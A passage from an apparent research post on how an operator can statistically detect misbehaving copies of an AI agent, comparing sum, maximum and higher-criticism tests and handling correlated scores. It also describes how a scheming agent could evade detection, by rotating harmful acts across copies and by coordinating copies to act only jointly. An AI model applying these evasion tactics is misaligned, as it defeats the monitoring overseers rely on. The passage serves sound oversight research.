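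CONCENTRATED is also harder to detect than its 4.61 nats suggest, because the operator doesn't know which copy to watch. One harmful act among 99 copies is ordinary. If the operator suspects every copy equally, the likelihood ratio is the number of acts divided by 0.99, and the expected evidence from one round is only about 0.57 nats. Three acts in a row by the same copy would be strong evidence, because the chance that any of 99 base copies would do this is about 1 in 10,000. But an agent can avoid this pattern by giving the act to a different copy each round, which leaves the operator with little more evidence per round than SPREAD provides.

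### Sums, maxima and higher criticism

The operator rarely knows how many copies deviate, so it has to choose a statistic that works for the patterns of deviation it considers likely. Suppose it has watched 10,000 copies long enough to give each a score that, under the base policy, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows how often three statistics detect three patterns when each statistic has a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

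| Deviation | Sum of scores | Largest score | Number of scores above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies shifted by 0.03 | 91% | 6% | 8% |
| 60 copies shifted by 2.2 | 37% | 58% | 88% |
| One copy shifted by 7 | 6% | over 99% | 6% |

The sum detects a slight shift in every copy, and the maximum detects one extreme copy. In the middle row, too few copies deviate to move the sum much, and each is too close to normal to stand out, but together they double the number of fairly high scores, from about 13 to 26.

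In practice nobody knows that 3 is the right cutoff. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) develops an idea of John Tukey's into a test called higher criticism, which tries every cutoff. For each cutoff, the test counts the scores above it, subtracts the number expected under the base policy, and divides the difference by its standard deviation. It then keeps the largest result. Trying many cutoffs creates more chances for a false alarm, so the alarm threshold has to be higher, and the test would catch the middle pattern less often than the 88% in the table.

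Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, worked out when each approach succeeds in a regression with p coefficients, of which about p^(1−α) are nonzero. A test that pools all the effects is essentially optimal for α up to 1/2, and testing the effects individually is optimal from 3/4 upward. Higher criticism works for every α above 1/2, including the range between 1/2 and 3/4, where the other two tests are suboptimal and sometimes powerless. For 10,000 copies, this loosely suggests pooling when more than about 100 deviate, testing copies individually when fewer than about 10 do, and using higher criticism between those numbers. The boundaries describe very large samples, so they are only a rough guide for a few hundred copies.

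### When the copies' scores are correlated

Correlation does the most damage to the sum. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent copies. With 1,300 copies and a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of harmful acts under the base policy rises from 3.6 to 13.4, which is enough to hide SPREAD's 13 extra acts. Adding copies barely helps, because the shared variation grows as fast as the signal. Base copies could easily be this correlated, since they have the same weights and may receive similar prompts on the same day.

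The maximum is much less sensitive. When normally distributed scores are positively correlated, the largest tends to be lower than among independent copies, so a threshold set for independent copies causes fewer false alarms. Subtracting the group's average from each score also removes the shared variation and makes a single deviating copy easier to see.

Correlated noise weakens higher criticism because it makes many scores cross a cutoff together. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) explains that the standard version performs poorly in such noise because it is based on each score's own distribution and largely ignores correlations between scores. The innovated version uses these correlations. In the extreme case, perfectly correlated noise is the same in every score, so it is easy to remove.

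However, removing what the copies have in common also removes any deviation they share. If every copy in SPREAD has become slightly more harmful, subtracting the group's average erases the shift that the sum was supposed to find. The operator can avoid this by running unmodified base copies on the same prompts at the same time and comparing the two groups' totals. The comparison cancels most of the variation that comes from the prompts and leaves any change in the agent.

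Coordination can be evidence even when no copy acts. In COORDINATED, each such round adds about 0.98 nats of evidence, because independent base copies would all refrain much less often. They would produce five such rounds in a row less than 1% of the time. The agent can remove this evidence by using the variant described earlier, in which the copies behave like base copies except when they all act. The operator then learns almost nothing until the first joint act, which takes 100 rounds on average.
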